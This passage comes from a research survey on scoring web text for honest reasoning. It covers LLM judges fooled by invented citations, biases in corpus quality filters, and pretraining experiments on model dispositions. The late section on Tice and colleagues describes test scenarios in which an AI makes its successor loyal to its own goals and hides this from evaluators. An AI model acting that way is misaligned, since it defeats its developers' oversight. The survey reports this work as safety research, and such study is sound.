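The references had a large effect on ChatGPT and almost none on GPT-4-Turbo. The differences are rough estimates, because the reference test used only 150 pairs and the baseline came from a larger set. The measure also counts every switch, including any away from the answer with the reference. Web addresses influenced judges less than books or quotations did.

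Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, ran a harder version of the test on newer models. They took 500 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. For each question, a model added invented citations, institutional references and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer and left the correct answer plain. In a separate test, also drawn from TruthfulQA, the wrong answer was assertive and the correct one was hedged. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer.

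| Judge | Wrong answer has citations | Same, with a warning | Same, after self-critique | Wrong answer is assertive, correct one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 92.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 99% of the time in the assertiveness test, so it evidently knew nearly all the answers. But when the wrong answer had invented citations, it chose that answer about a fifth of the time. Gemma, a smaller open model from Google, did no better than chance. Hedging had disrupted some of the judges in the earlier study, but it hardly affected the strongest judges in this one.

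The experiment tests only the hardest combination, a sound plain answer against an unsound academic one. It leaves out sound academic and unsound plain answers, so its results can't separate the effects of substance and style. The rewritten answers also changed several things at once, so jargon may have caused some of the errors attributed to citations.

### AuthorityBench

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) uses a design very close to the four-version test, but varies citations instead of register. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, crosses true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, and also presents each claim without a citation. The 220,564 prompts cover general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and use 40 different wordings. Seven models responded to the prompts, and a judge model, Qwen3-8B, decided whether each response contained something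 false, which the paper counts as a hallucination.

True claims with fabricated citations produced the most hallucinations in every model. Their hallucination rate was 3 to 22 percentage points higher than for the same claims without a citation, depending on the model, and ranged from 35% to almost 78% on general knowledge. Real citations also raised the rate on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 16 points.

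On false claims, fabricated citations made Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini hallucinate less, by up to 14 points, but made two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini hallucinate more, by up to about 5 points. They had no clear effect on DeepSeek V3.2.

Khurana and colleagues describe the general result as models deferring to authority, but that doesn't fit the first group well. A model that defers to citations should accept more claims, both true and false, so it should make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones. Llama, Claude and GPT did the opposite. A simpler explanation is that the citation lowered their confidence in whatever claim it accompanied, perhaps because the source was unfamiliar or irrelevant to the subject.

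The numbers are harder to interpret because the judge, Qwen3-8B, is a small model that can't look up whether a source exists and gives only one yes-or-no label. It agreed well with people on a sample of 1,500 responses (a kappa of 0.83). But if a model accepted a true claim and also repeated an invented source as genuine, the judge might call that a hallucination, even though it is a very different failure from denying the claim.

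The general-knowledge claims come from Wikipedia and have no academic sources, so the team took the author, journal and year for their "real" citations from its collections for the other three subjects. A true claim about a film might cite a genuine medical paper. This doesn't affect the figures for fabricated citations, but it means that the general-knowledge comparison between real and fabricated citations is between two kinds of irrelevant source.

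In AuthorityBench, the presence of a citation affected the models' answers, but the prestige of the journal made no consistent difference. The benchmark doesn't test how models score texts, but if the same pattern holds there, a page could gain or lose as much from citing an obscure journal as from citing *Nature*.

### Why earlier models seemed to ignore references

Wan, Wallace and Klein reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024). They collected real web pages that disagree on contentious questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only that text, and recorded which way it answered. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these contests in which the model's answer agreed with it.

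The researchers then had a model edit the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or rewriting in a more neutral or technical style had no effect or made the paragraphs slightly less convincing. As a control, the researchers added only "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Adding an opening sentence naming the question the text was about raised the win rate substantially. They concluded that models relied on how relevant a text was to the question and largely ignored features that people care about.

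The models were older, among them Llama 2, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, but their age probably does not fully explain the result. Ye and colleagues tested judges from about the same period, and references influenced several of them.

The difference in task probably matters more. Wan and colleagues asked the model a question about the world and observed which text its answer followed. Ye and colleagues and Yin and colleagues asked the model which answer was better, and a citation looks like a mark of quality. The texts Wan and colleagues compared also differed less. Their paragraphs came from real pages that already contained names, studies and figures, so one more reference would add little, whereas Yin and colleagues compared an answer that had citations with one that had none.

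If the task explains why the studies' results differ, document scoring is closer to the two later studies, because scoring with a rubric means judging quality directly. The same people would need to run both tasks on the same models to confirm this explanation.

Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate each paragraph's convincingness on a scale of 1 to 5, much as a rater of web pages would. The ratings had little correlation with the win rates, so at least for those models, scoring a document in isolation was a poor way to predict which document would change the answer. A developer who wants training text that a model finds convincing for good reasons can't assume that a rubric score will identify it.

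### Weighing evidence without the prose

A rater that ignored style would still need to judge how strongly the evidence supports a claim. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill in language models with a benchmark called EDB-Bio. Each of its 96,000 problems states a biological hypothesis, for example that a drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a certain type of cancer cell. The model receives up to 16 results from related experiments, all in the same terse format, and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct answer comes from an experiment withheld from the model.

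The uniform format leaves almost no style to respond to, and the task was still difficult for strong models. The researchers measured ranking with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a random true hypothesis than to a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.737 and Claude Opus 5 0.752, so both could tell better-supported hypotheses from worse ones to a useful degree.

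The models' stated probabilities were much worse. Neither model's Brier score was significantly better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. The probabilities tended to be too low. The models also revised their answers by more than the evidence justified, and the order of the results affected their answers.

Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, on objectives that reward accurate probabilities. The version that ranked hypotheses best reached an AUROC of 0.820 and a Brier score of 0.177. When they trained on two areas of biology and tested on a third, the model stayed calibrated but lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were true, because it lacked the knowledge that the new area required.

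EDB-Bio covers only one science, and the evidence on ordinary web pages can be much easier to judge or much vaguer. Still, it suggests a limit on what a rubric can achieve. A current model could probably sort pages into rough bands on the draft rubric's evidence item. The confidence item is harder because the rater has to compare the writer's certainty with the certainty that the evidence justifies, and the models it tested were poor at estimating how much certainty the evidence justifies.

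### Which signal is easiest to fake

Cited evidence is the easiest signal to fake, because inventing a reference takes no effort. In the test by Yin and colleagues, invented references led a capable 2026 judge to choose a fifth of the wrong answers. This is a problem because cited evidence was also the signal most closely associated with accuracy in the observational studies.

Hedges are as easy to add as citations, but most current scoring gives writers no reason to fake them, because judges tend to mark hedged text down. The likely error with hedges is therefore to reject an honest writer, whereas citations lead judges to accept a dishonest one. A rubric that rewards hedging could change this, because a document could then earn points for "some uncertainty remains" without saying what is uncertain. None of these experiments used such a rubric.

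Fair treatment of opposing views takes more work to fake than citations or hedges, because the writer has to state an objection and reply to it. A language model can also do this quickly, especially if it picks a weak objection. The evidence is thin because controlled studies of model raters have tested citations and hedges far more than rebuttals, and that lack of testing is no reason to consider the signal robust.

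### Rubrics, pairs and checking the source

The easiest remedy is a better instruction. When Yin and colleagues warned the judge about misleading signs of authority, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate fell from 21% to 9%, and Gemma's from 49% to 25%. This is a large improvement for one added paragraph, but a developer who used these judges to upweight pages would still include many falsehoods that look authoritative.

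Asking the judge to criticise its own verdict afterwards worked less well for citations than the warning did. Of the 106 pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong without a warning, self-critique corrected 28 and the warning 62. In a typical failure, the model recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still concluded that its original verdict was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Self-critique did better than the warning on some other biases, such as a preference for long answers. It takes extra passes through the model, but a developer would need them only for the sample that the large model rates.

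Both methods involve naming the bias in advance. Accuracy on the citation test was 84.4% when the self-critique prompt named the problem and 80.8% when it mentioned only "any systematic bias". A trained bias detector did worse than no detector in five of nine tests on kinds of bias it hadn't seen in training. Rubric writers should therefore list the specific tricks they expect, and test for others. The draft rubric already gives little credit for a bare name and date, because raters also check whether the document explains what the evidence showed and how readers could check it. But a writer who invents a study can also invent its findings, as with the Leeds trial of beetroot juice.

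Comparing documents in pairs helps when raters use a scale differently, but it doesn't solve this problem. The failures in EMBER's last comparison and in both studies of invented references all happened in pairs. Putting a plain text next to an academic one may make the difference in register more noticeable. Pairs would be more useful if both texts were in the same register, for example if a model first rewrote each in plain prose. That is expensive, and the rewriting could lose the details that distinguish good evidence from bad, so it would need its own test.

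Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained annotators, or several annotators with careful methods for combining their judgements. Training is more promising here, because their crowdworkers shared a bias towards trusting confident prose, and adding raters helps only if they don't share that bias.

Checking the cited source is the only remedy that deals with fake evidence directly. Khurana and colleagues list giving a judge access to a live citation database as a priority for future work. EMBER supports this indirectly, since most judges were less influenced by hedges when they had a reference answer. A simple program could check whether a paper exists, which would catch the fake Leeds trial. If the paper is real but found something other than what the document claims, a model would have to read it to catch the error.

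The small model that scores the whole corpus can't easily learn to make checks of this kind. The text doesn't show whether a reference is genuine, so a small model trained on verified ratings would learn only what pages with genuine references tend to look like, and a good forgery looks the same. The check has to come after the small model has chosen its pages. If a developer plans to train a model on the top 5% of pages seven times each, verifying references in that 5% takes a twentieth of the work of verifying them everywhere, and those are the pages where a forgery would do the most damage.

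## Corpus studies: what existing large-scale scorers select

Developers already score trillions of tokens of web text, but they designed their scorers to find pages that teach well, read well or improve a model's exam results. Among the best documented, FineWeb-Edu gives a single score for educational value, QuRating rates four qualities and propella-1 labels 18 properties. None measures hedging or citation of sources, and only propella-1 touches on the treatment of opposing views. Records of what these scorers select are still useful, because a scorer for honest reasoning would work in much the same way and could favour the same kinds of text.

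### One score for educational value

Penedo and colleagues selected the pages in FineWeb-Edu with a scorer that rates usefulness for teaching from 0 to 5, so a page can score well without naming a source or expressing uncertainty. Developers still train on the collection, and *EngGPT2* (2026) lists it among the sources for a new open model.

*GneissWeb* (2025) reports that lowering the minimum score from 3 to 2 increases the text kept from 1.3 trillion tokens to 5.4 trillion. Penedo and colleagues chose 3 because it gave the best balance between results on tests of knowledge and on other tests, such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks a sensible ending for a short passage. None of these tests measures honesty, so a developer could not use them to set a minimum score for honest reasoning.

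The team compared 50,000 pages from before filtering with 50,000 from after and found that the shares of business, finance and law had fallen, along with those of entertainment and travel. Idahl and colleagues point out that legal analysis can contain deep reasoning and still get a low educational score because it wasn't written to teach. Good legal writing also has to address the other side's case, so filtering for educational value probably removes some of the best examples of fair treatment of opposing views.

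Filtering also shifted the register of the text. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code, while models trained on the unfiltered pages were better at predicting Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. This happened despite the instruction to focus on school-level knowledge, though the shift might have been larger without it.

The related scorer for FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages described in *EngGPT2*, comes closer to rating reasoning. It was trained on a million rated samples and takes into account how clear a page's logic is and how well the page sets out its steps. Mathematics is an unusual case, though, because a correct proof doesn't need hedging or a discussion of opposing views.

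### Four qualities, judged in pairs

Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of texts on four qualities, using 250,000 pairs for each.

| Quality | What the judge looked for | Nearest signal |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | More polished and beautiful writing | None |
| Facts and trivia | More facts, especially specific or obscure ones | Cited evidence, though the facts need no source |
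| Educational value | Clear explanations, step-by-step reasoning, questions and answers | None directly |
| Required expertise | More prior knowledge needed to understand the text | None |

While testing prompts for the style question, the team noticed that "polished" favoured academic writing and "beautiful" favoured literary writing. Similarly, a rubric that asks for "rigorous" or "scholarly" reasoning could easily select for register rather than the quality of the reasoning.

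Wettig and colleagues then trained a small model to give each text a rating *s*, so that the probability of text B beating text A is

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A))

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with each rating equal to the logarithm of a text's strength. To choose training text, they scaled the ratings to a standard deviation of 1 and drew documents at random, each with a chance proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is the document's scaled rating and τ, the temperature, controls how strict the selection is. At a temperature of 2, a document two standard deviations above average has e^(2/2) ≈ 2.7 times the chance of an average one. At a temperature of 1 it has 7.4 times the chance, and as the temperature approaches 0 only the top documents are selected.

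Each model trained on 30 billion tokens. Random selection gave an average score of 44.9% across ten tests. Selection by educational value at a temperature of 2 gave 46.7%, about the same as training on 50% more random text. Selection by writing style gave 45.0%, almost no better than random, which is some evidence that a developer could remove register from a score without losing much on these tests.

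Some pages with high educational ratings were also about schools and universities but taught the reader nothing, a problem the team call a shortcut. A scorer for honest reasoning could similarly overrate pages about honesty, such as a university's mission statement on open inquiry or a conspiracy site that urges readers to follow the evidence.

### How propella-1 rates reasoning

propella-1 is a family of three small language models that label each document on 18 properties, among them educational value, commercial bias and reasoning. Idahl and colleagues trained it on labels from several large models, which worked from a rubric of about 8,000 words. They have released just over three billion annotations. The models can read up to 64,000 tokens, so they would see a list of references at the end of most articles.

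The property closest to honest reasoning is "reasoning indicators", which has five levels:

| Level | What the rubric describes |
|---|---|
| None | Lists, simple narratives or pure description |
| Minimal | Mostly facts, with few links between ideas |
| Basic reasoning | Simple cause and effect |
| Explanatory | Clear accounts of how or why something works |
| Analytical | Arguments in several steps that consider multiple perspectives or variables and draw conclusions from evidence |

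The top level overlaps with two of the three signals, but a writer can consider several variables, such as temperature and pressure, without mentioning anyone who disagrees, and can draw a conclusion from evidence without saying where the evidence came from. The rubric comes closest to rewarding doubt in its list of further clues, which includes counterexamples, failed attempts and "limitations".

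The rubric also offers shortcuts, and these drop most of what makes the top level interesting. A quick decision tree assigns "analytical" to any proof, derivation or multi-step argument with intermediate claims, without asking about perspectives or evidence. Another shortcut counts words such as "because", "therefore", "thus" and "hence". Five of them per thousand tokens, or two structural features such as a proof block, are enough for at least "explanatory". Here is an invented passage that would pass:

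> The flag moved, therefore there was air. Because there was air, the astronauts were indoors, and hence in a studio. Thus the photographs are fake, and we conclude that the landings were too.

It has five cue words in three sentences, and the decision tree might even label it "analytical" because of its chain of intermediate claims. The sound, plain version of the speed hump argument contains none of the listed words, even though it includes a comparison of Mill Lane with four other streets and a hedged conclusion.

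The shortcuts may have had little influence on the training labels. The large models that produced the labels also had the full definitions, and a capable model would probably notice that the moon argument is absurd. But Idahl and colleagues do not report how often the labels followed the word counts, so anyone who wants to use this property for honest reasoning should first test it on passages like these two.

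Another property, commercial bias, comes close to measuring how a text treats opposing views, because one of its indicators is whether the text mentions alternatives and drawbacks. But it covers only commercial influence, so a one-sided political essay could get the best possible mark.

The team tested propella-1 on 3,000 documents against labels from Google's Gemini-3-Pro. The largest version scored 0.779 on a weighted average of three agreement measures, one of them a weighted kappa. No people labelled the test documents, so the score measures how closely a small model matches a large one. The team acknowledge that the two models may share errors, and say they have not yet tested whether filtering with these labels produces better models.

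The annotations do show why a single score is not enough. The team examined 10,000 documents from each of five quality tiers in Nemotron-CC, a large English web collection, and found pages with heavy commercial bias even in the "high" tier. In German text, documents that began as PDFs were about 12 times as likely as ordinary web pages to contain analytical reasoning. Selecting for analytical reasoning would therefore change the mix of document types considerably, much as FineWeb-Edu changed the mix of topics.

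### What it costs to score a corpus

The largest propella-1 model labels 27 documents a second on an Nvidia H100, a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, a million documents take 10.3 hours and a billion take about 10,300 hours. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, labeling a billion documents costs about $20,600.

The table compares the scorers' costs per billion tokens, assuming 1,000 tokens per document for propella-1. All three figures are for the same type of processor.

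| Scorer | Processor hours per billion tokens | Hours for 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.4 | 6,000 |
| QuRating | 2.0 | 30,000 |
| propella-1 (largest model) | 10.3 | 154,500 |

Most of propella-1's running time goes to reading the documents, since its answers are short. Cutting the 18 properties to the three signals would therefore save little time, and scoring three signals on top of the existing 18 properties would take little extra time.

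A developer could save money by running the cheap scorer on every page and the expensive one only on the top-scoring tenth, which would take 6,000 + 15,450 = 21,450 hours. But if the cheap scorer dropped most forum posts, no later step could recover the honestly reasoned ones.

### What upweighting does to the mix

Suppose that a share *p* of the text qualifies and the developer shows it *k* times. Its new share of the training mix is

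kp / (1 − p + kp)

If 3% of the text qualifies and is used three times in training, while the rest is used once, its share becomes 0.09 / (0.97 + 0.09) ≈ 8.5%. If it is used seven times, its share becomes 0.21 / (0.97 + 0.21) ≈ 17.8%. If the total amount of training stays fixed, training on the remaining text falls by about 6% in the first case and 15% in the second.

These figures assume a perfect scorer. When few pages qualify, even a small error rate on the rest can remove much of the benefit. Suppose the scorer finds 70% of the qualifying pages and wrongly passes 2% of the others. Per 100 pages of equal length, it would pass 2.1 qualifying pages and 1.94 others, so nearly half of its selections would be wrong. After training on every selected page three times, qualifying pages would make up 6.7% of the mix, and the share of wrongly selected pages would have risen from 1.9% to 5.4%.

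The wrongly selected pages would also resemble each other. The experiments on academic style suggest that many would merely sound careful, and the model would see those three times as often too.

### Whose pages pass a quality filter

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3 (2020) to study whose writing quality filters exclude. The filter learned, without a rubric, to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages. It gives each new text a probability of belonging to the first group.

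They applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, which cover similar subjects in places with very different incomes. Articles scored higher on average if the school was in a richer, more urban or better educated area, though each effect was modest. Scores were about 1 point higher in areas with twice the house prices, 14 percentage points more urban residents or 17 percentage points more graduates. The effects add up, so a school in an area with four times the house prices, 42 percentage points more urban residents and 34 percentage points more graduates would score about 7 points higher. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

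Topic and length mattered more. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. The penalty for pronouns would be a serious fault in a scorer for honest reasoning, because people often admit doubt in the first person.

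The filter also did not help identify accurate news. Gururangan and colleagues scored 9,900 articles from outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated unreliable, and found no significant difference in scores. With samples this large, the test would have detected a gap of about two percentage points in the share of articles below a given score, so any real difference is small. A scorer for honest reasoning should do better on the same articles, and running it on them would be an easy early test.

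This filter is old and simple, but newer scorers also favor some kinds of text over others. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites that have a page about their creator, such as "about me", and paired that page with another from the same site. The study extracted the creators' jobs, interests and locations, then ran ten filters on the paired pages. Some filters measured quality, and others checked that the text was in English.

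A filter with no preferences, set to keep the top 10% of pages, would keep about 10% from every group. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter kept 38% of the pages from news correspondents' sites and 34% from historians' sites. When the team instead removed the lowest-scoring 10%, it removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. Another filter, trained to recognise pages like those Wikipedia cites as references, removed 25% of quilters' pages. Resembling a page that Wikipedia cites is clearly different from giving good evidence. A home inspector who explains how she traced a damp patch to a cracked pipe gives good first-hand evidence.

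Nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations, even among pages on the same topic. Lucy and colleagues had predicted the opposite because organisations can afford editors, but organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. So a developer can't rely on guessing which groups a new scorer will favour.

Wettig and colleagues applied their own ratings to the same websites, again choosing 10% of pages but with the gentler random selection. Choosing by required expertise kept 22% of pages from postdoctoral fellows and 6% from quilters. Choosing by writing style kept 8% of pages from YouTubers and 8% from hackers. Taking only the top-rated pages made the differences much larger. Gentle upweighting is therefore safer than a hard cutoff when nobody yet knows which kinds of pages a scorer rates highly.

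### What a change of register does to the model

A scorer that shifts the mix of registers (types of web text) also changes what the model can do. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of identical design, each on up to 100 billion tokens from a single register. They compared these models with one trained on the natural mix, using nine multiple-choice benchmarks.

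The natural mix beat every individual register except a hybrid of instructions and information. Opinion, which includes reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, gave the fourth-best model, and news gave one of the worst. Combining registers worked better still. The best mixture contained instructions, descriptions, the hybrid and opinion, and it beat a model trained on FineWeb, the collection from which Penedo and colleagues made FineWeb-Edu. Adding opinion to the mixture helped a lot, but adding discussion forums and interviews made the results worse.

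These results should make a developer cautious about scoring for honest reasoning across a whole corpus. A scorer for cited evidence would probably select more news and less opinion, because journalists usually name their sources. The model could then lose general ability, and the developer could wrongly blame the honesty training. A scorer for the treatment of opposing views might instead select more forum posts, where opponents answer each other, with a similar loss of ability.

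The study trained only one model on each dataset, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. Its benchmarks measured knowledge and common sense, but not whether a model admits what it doesn't know. Forum text might improve that even if it lowers benchmark scores.

### Testing an honesty score for the same fault

A developer can test for register bias by comparing the results of two ways of selecting pages. One ranks the whole corpus together. The other ranks each page only against pages on the same topic and in the same register, and keeps the same share of each group. In an invented example, the developer keeps 50 of 1,000 pages on one topic.

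| Register | Pages | Kept when ranked together | Kept when ranked within register | Kept both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 100 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Forum posts | 300 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| How-to pages | 600 | 8 | 30 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 25 |

Ranking pages within each register instead of all together changes half of the selection. Ranking them all together keeps 30% of research reports but barely 1% of how-to pages. Twenty-five of those reports are selected only because they score above pages in other registers. Ranking within registers replaces them with 22 how-to pages and 3 forum posts.

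The comparison doesn't show which selection is better, because research reports may be more carefully argued. Someone has to read the 25 reports that dropped out and the 25 pages that replaced them, apply the draft rubric and check some of the claims. If the reports are much better argued, their higher scores were justified. If the two sets are about equally good, the scores reflected register rather than the quality of the argument.

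Ranking within registers also has a risk, because it gives every register a share of the training data whether or not it is worth including. The collection that Myntti and colleagues used contains about 421 billion tokens of advertising and commercial pages and 306 billion of machine-translated text, compared with 100 billion of how-to instructions. Taking the best 5% of each register would still give the model a lot of advertising, though only the most careful examples. A minimum score for every page would prevent this, provided the developer sets it low enough for plain writing to pass.

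The groups also have to be narrow enough. Wettig and colleagues kept the proportions of their sources fixed when they selected text, but ordinary web pages made up most of the corpus, and topics and registers could still shift within them. *Organize the Web* (2025) introduces WebOrganizer, a tool that sorts web pages by topic and format, and shows that developers can combine these finer labels with quality filtering. The Olmo 3 recipe already ranks pages within 24 topics, which addresses shifts in topic but not in register.

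Bias can remain within a group, so the next step is to compare the pages the scorer kept in each group with those it dropped. A developer could compare their length, first-person words and cue words such as "therefore", and, on the websites that Lucy and colleagues collected, their authors' jobs. Suppose the scorer keeps 10% of how-to pages about house repairs, but 20% of those by surveyors and 4% of those by homeowners. Surveyors may give better evidence, or they may only sound more professional. To help tell which, the developer could rewrite some of the homeowners' pages in a surveyor's style, with the same evidence and doubts, and if the scores rise, the scorer is responding to style.

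High school newspapers would also be a good test, since their authors are close in age and write about similar things. A gap in scores between rich and poor areas would not prove bias, because wealthier schools may teach pupils to argue better, but the same rewriting test would apply.

With 24 topics and the nine main registers from Myntti and colleagues, such a test would have 216 groups. A sample of a million pages would put about 4,600 in the average group, and the top 5% of that is about 230 pages, although rare combinations such as spoken science would have far fewer. Idahl and colleagues have released labels for document type and industry, but most of their annotations cover European languages other than English, and their largest set of English web pages had already passed a quality filter. Labelling a fresh million English pages with propella-1 would take about ten processor hours,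 so most of the expense would be paying people to read the pages on which the two selections disagree.

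## Training experiments: whether the mix of documents changes a model's dispositions

Even a perfect scorer would only identify carefully reasoned pages. Giving those pages more weight in training should make a model better at predicting careful prose, but a developer wants an assistant that admits when it doesn't know something. The case for expecting the first to produce the second rests mostly on a theory about how models represent authors, plus a few experiments on related kinds of text.

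### The persona account

The web contains both true and false claims about vaccines, so a model trained to predict web text has to be able to produce either. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the model does this by learning which kinds of author make which claims. The BBC and the *New York Times*, for example, hold similar beliefs and write in similar styles, so a model can group them under a shared profile, called a persona. If the context suggests that one of these authors is writing, the model continues with what such an author would probably say.

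On this account, upweighting would train the model on more text by authors who cite evidence, admit doubt and answer objections, and the model would learn that these habits go together. Post-training would then teach the assistant to write like one of these authors, so it would show the same habits even on topics that none of the upweighted pages covered.

Some evidence suggests that truthfulness can spread between unrelated topics. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned an early chat model, Alpaca, on truthful answers to 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA and tested it on the other 164. By their own grading, the share of truthful answers rose from 32% to 58%. The facts in the training questions did not help answer the test questions, and fine-tuning on two ordinary question-and-answer collections produced no such gain. When they trained the model on false answers instead, the share fell to 7%.

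But on 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The researchers point out that "no" is often the right answer on TruthfulQA, which may explain part of the larger gain there.

They also trained models on artificial text in which invented authors write equations. Each operation has a true and a false meaning, so 3 and 2 might give 5 (addition, the true meaning) or 1 (subtraction, the false one). In one version, some authors were nearly always right about every operation and others nearly always wrong. A model trained on this text correctly predicted that a reliable author would also be right about an operation that author had not used in the training text. In the other version, the main authors were each right about a different pair of operations. The model then predicted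 that the most reliable author would get the new operation wrong, because the most similar author in the training text had got it wrong.

So a model can learn a general trait of truthfulness if some authors are reliable across many subjects. In the experiment with equations, the reliable authors had nothing else in common, but on the web they also tend to share a formal style. Formality is easier for a model to learn by predicting tokens because it affects the choice of words in almost every sentence, while accuracy may affect only a number or the word "not". The model could therefore learn a persona that is mostly formal vocabulary, and produce falsehoods in the same style.

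Joshi and colleagues show in experiments that some feature lets a model group truthful authors, but they don't know what the feature is or whether it is spurious. They found that a simple classifier could partly predict whether the model's answer would be truthful from the model's internal numbers before it answered. Those numbers contained nothing about the answer yet, so the researchers suggest that the classifier was picking up the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

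The account also covers only part of epistemic honesty. Joshi and colleagues deal with falsehoods that appear in the training text, such as popular myths, and exclude those that a model makes up. A model could learn to avoid all such myths and still invent references, or answers about events after its training data ended.

### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Tice and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on changing a model's dispositions through its pretraining text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The versions differed only in what their training text contained about AI. In two versions, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. One version's documents described AIs that behaved badly when the stakes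 were high, and the other's described AIs that considered the bad option and rejected it, along with their reasons.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Making it loyal to the AI's own goals is the misaligned action, which the AI would have to hide from evaluators. The team wrote synthetic documents about scenarios similar to 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and podcasts. They wrote none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action before post-training.

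| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents on misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents on aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% is the more impressive result, because the model had no documents about those scenarios. Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones, which might be a reason for developers interested in honest reasoning to upweight careful pages and not worry too much about deleting careless ones.

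Much of the effect survived post-training, which used the same 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers for every model. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs also ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

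Putting the documents only in the last tenth of training, or even only in the last 1%, gave most of the benefit of including them throughout. General ability fell modestly. The average score across seven standard tests dropped from 0.49 to 0.45 when the documents appeared throughout training, and to 0.47 when they appeared late.

There are reasons for caution. The questions are simple, and the team trained only one model per condition, so nobody knows how much the results would vary by chance. Post-training did not include the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that large developers now use. The documents also didn't protect the model from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

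For honest reasoning, the main limitation is that the documents described AIs behaving well. The model learned what to expect of an AI and then met test questions about an AI. The equivalent for honesty would be a news story about an AI that told a nurse it didn't know the correct dose of a drug. A well-argued web page on speed humps doesn't mention AI, so for its reasoning to affect an assistant, the model would have to learn the habits of the page's author and then apply them to a different character. This experiment doesn't test whether that happens.

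### A model that comments on what it reads

Minder and colleagues used training text closer to ordinary text, adding moral reflections to about 10% of web pages. The reflections were written in the first person, averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.5% of the training text. Each one commented on the page up to that point in light of a constitution, a document setting out the values the team wanted. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless, so that the model would not learn to reflect only on harmful pages.

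They then gave each model dilemmas that set values against each other. In one, an AI discovers faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or stay quiet so that patients can keep getting the drug. Models with 3 billion parameters that were trained on reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values. The other models preferred learning and creativity.

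This is the most direct evidence that pretraining text can raise the priority of something like honesty, but it comes with conditions:

- It took scale. Models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on a fifth as much text, showed no such change in priorities.
- It took an early start. Models that trained on the same reflections only in midtraining kept the priorities of the ordinary models.
- It depended on post-training. Minder and colleagues rewrote the post-training answers in the voice of the reflections. With the original answers, early reflections gave little advantage in avoiding risky choices in the dilemmas.

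At the smaller scale, the team also replaced the reflections with third-person ones or plain summaries. On a test of whether the model follows the constitution, both did about as well as no reflections. That is discouraging for upweighting, because ordinary web pages aren't written in the model's own voice either. But the smaller models are a weak guide, since some benefits appeared only at the larger scale.

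The results on timing conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, who got most of their effect from documents added late. Perhaps a model can quickly learn how a kind of character behaves in a kind of situation, but needs longer to change which values it puts first. This is only a guess, because the two teams also used different documents, tests and post-training. Timing matters for cost, because a developer can repeat midtraining many times but can seldom afford to repeat pretraining.

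A model can also rank truthfulness highly without being epistemically honest. For example, it can choose to report the faked trial and still state a wrong dose with complete confidence. The researchers inferred the model's values from the probabilities it gave to fixed options, because small models often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. They did not measure calibration.

### Animal compassion and later training

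Whether a disposition lasts depends on later training. Two studies of models' compassion for animals are useful because ordinary post-training barely covers the subject, so any loss of compassion is unlikely to come from examples that argue against it.

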